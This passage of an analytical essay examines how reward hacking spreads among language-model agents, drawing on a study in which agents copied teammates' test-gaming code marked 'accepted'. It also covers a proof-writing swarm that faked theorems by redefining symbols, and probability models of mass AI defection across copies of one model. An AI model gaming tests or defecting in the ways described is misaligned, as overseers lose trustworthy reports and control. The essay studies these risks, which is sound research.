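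A large group may still be more predictable than its members. *Indirect tipping* (2026) studies how large a committed minority must be to replace a shared convention, such as the word "Green", in a population of language-model agents. As the population grew, this critical size approached the value given by a mean-field model, which replaces individual interactions with an average. Something similar seems to hold for people. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites controlled experiments by Andreoni and colleagues in which measurable features of a population predicted its tipping point. But choosing between two colour words is routine, and Kurzman's argument is about breaks with routine.

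### One accepted cheat

The best evidence on how misbehaviour spreads between AI agents comes from programming tasks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, each a separate session of a model. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent received a problem with one faulty test, which any correct solution would fail. Agents were instructed not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

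Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7 per cent of the time when it worked alone. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. These were live teams, so some of the difference may come from problems that made cheating more tempting for everyone. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained:

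| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna cheated 44 per cent of the time, far more often than when it worked alone, apparently because one sentence in the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

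All the Luna agents had the same weights, so the differences between them must have come from the problems they received and the random choice of tokens. The top row therefore doesn't show thresholds that each agent brought to the task, though read that way it would give 44 per cent of them a threshold of 0 and another 52 per cent a threshold of 1. The number of cheats was also not the only thing that mattered. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. After a warning from an honest teammate, the cheating rate was 82 per cent if the record showed the cheat as accepted, but only 20 per cent if the cheat had no label.

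Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

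Outside such experiments, it is harder to tell whether agents influence one another. Granovetter borrows Max Weber's example of people on a street who open their umbrellas at the same time because it has started to rain, not because they are copying each other. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises a similar doubt about a swarm of agents that shared exploits on a message board. The agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

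Agents may also oppose cheating, which a threshold for joining cannot describe. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to make an unproven theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols, and others then picked up the trick from a shared library. According to the technology site tbreak, about 24 per cent of the agents acted as whistleblowers, for example by auditing the fake proofs or warning their peers, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

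### Whether the cheating was already in the model

Vaid never changed any model's weights, so the tendency to copy an accepted cheat was fixed before any agent saw one. It is less clear whether that tendency was stored. In their reasoning, agents often gave the acceptance as a reason for copying. Vaid also trained a probe on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to detect a statement that cheating was permitted. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35, though the margins of error overlap. Perhaps these models have a general feature for permission and apply it to whatever the record contains, much as Cummins's chess program brings out its queen by following a rule about high-rated pieces.

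But the record also shows agents how to cheat. When lone agents saw a working cheat from an unnamed source, the number who cheated rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. About a third of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had read the cheat and, in nearly every case, rejected it. Some agents may have worked out from the code that there was a way to pass.

The effect could outlast the problem that caused it. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rates were 39 and 32 per cent. The effect therefore depended largely on the conversation staying in context. This doesn't settle whether the response was encoded in advance or computed on encounter, because a stored disposition might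 also need the conversation to keep it active.

A better test would first measure how readily each of several dozen models bends a rule when something hints that this is acceptable, using tasks that involve neither code nor other agents, such as expense claims. Researchers could then use these measurements to predict how often each model copies an accepted cheat. Accurate predictions would suggest that a general disposition had settled the response beforehand. Researchers could also suppress the permission feature while an agent reads the record, and see whether cheating falls to the rate for agents working alone. If the predictions were wrong, suppression did not reduce cheating to that rate, and the rate of cheating depended on small details of the record, it would be more accurate to say that the agents computed the response on encounter. The second problem in the networks is a reason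 to take this possibility seriously, because the same model went from frequent cheating to none.

### Nine hundred systems on three models

Thousands of AI systems may run on copies of one model, whereas Granovetter's rioters are all different people. Suppose 900 systems run on three models, with 300 copies of each. If every system has an independent 2 per cent chance of defecting in a crisis, about 18 will defect, and nearly always between 9 and 27. The chance that 300 or more defect is less than 1 in 10^250.

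Now suppose that copies of a model always respond alike, and that each model has an independent 2 per cent chance of being one whose copies all defect. The average is still 3 × 0.02 × 300 = 18. But the chance that at least one model fails, and takes 300 systems with it, is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9 per cent.

In the other 94.1 per cent of cases, none of the 900 systems defects. If the three models had learned the same weakness from similar training data, their failures would not be independent either, and in the extreme case there would be a 2 per cent chance that all 900 defect.

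Copies also make testing more efficient. If all 300 would respond alike, an informative test of one copy shows what the other 299 would do, so three tests, one for each group of 300, cover all 900 systems. If the 900 systems were unrelated, testing one would reveal little about the others.

Real copies would receive different messages, which weakens both effects. Suppose each model has a 4 per cent chance of having a weakness, and only half of its copies meet a context that triggers it. The average is still 18 defections, but a single weak model now produces about 150, and the chance of 300 or more falls from 5.9 to about 0.2 per cent. Each test also becomes less informative, because it may have used a harmless context. One clean test lowers the probability that the model has the weakness only from 4 to about 2 per cent. Ten clean tests in independently chosen contexts would lower it to about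 0.004 per cent, if those contexts resembled the ones in the crisis.

These figures leave out any influence between systems. Suppose every system that would not defect on its own does so after seeing ten others defect. With independent risks, the chance that all 900 defect is about 98 per cent, because at least ten would almost certainly defect on their own. With identical copies, the chance is 5.9 per cent, because usually no model defects on its own. If the systems follow only after seeing 100 defections, identical copies carry the greater risk of all 900 defecting. The 18 or so independent defectors are too few to trigger the rest, while a single failed model still supplies 300 and brings in the other 600. A model that never follows the others, as Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, would keep its 300 copies out of the cascade unless it defected for its own reasons.
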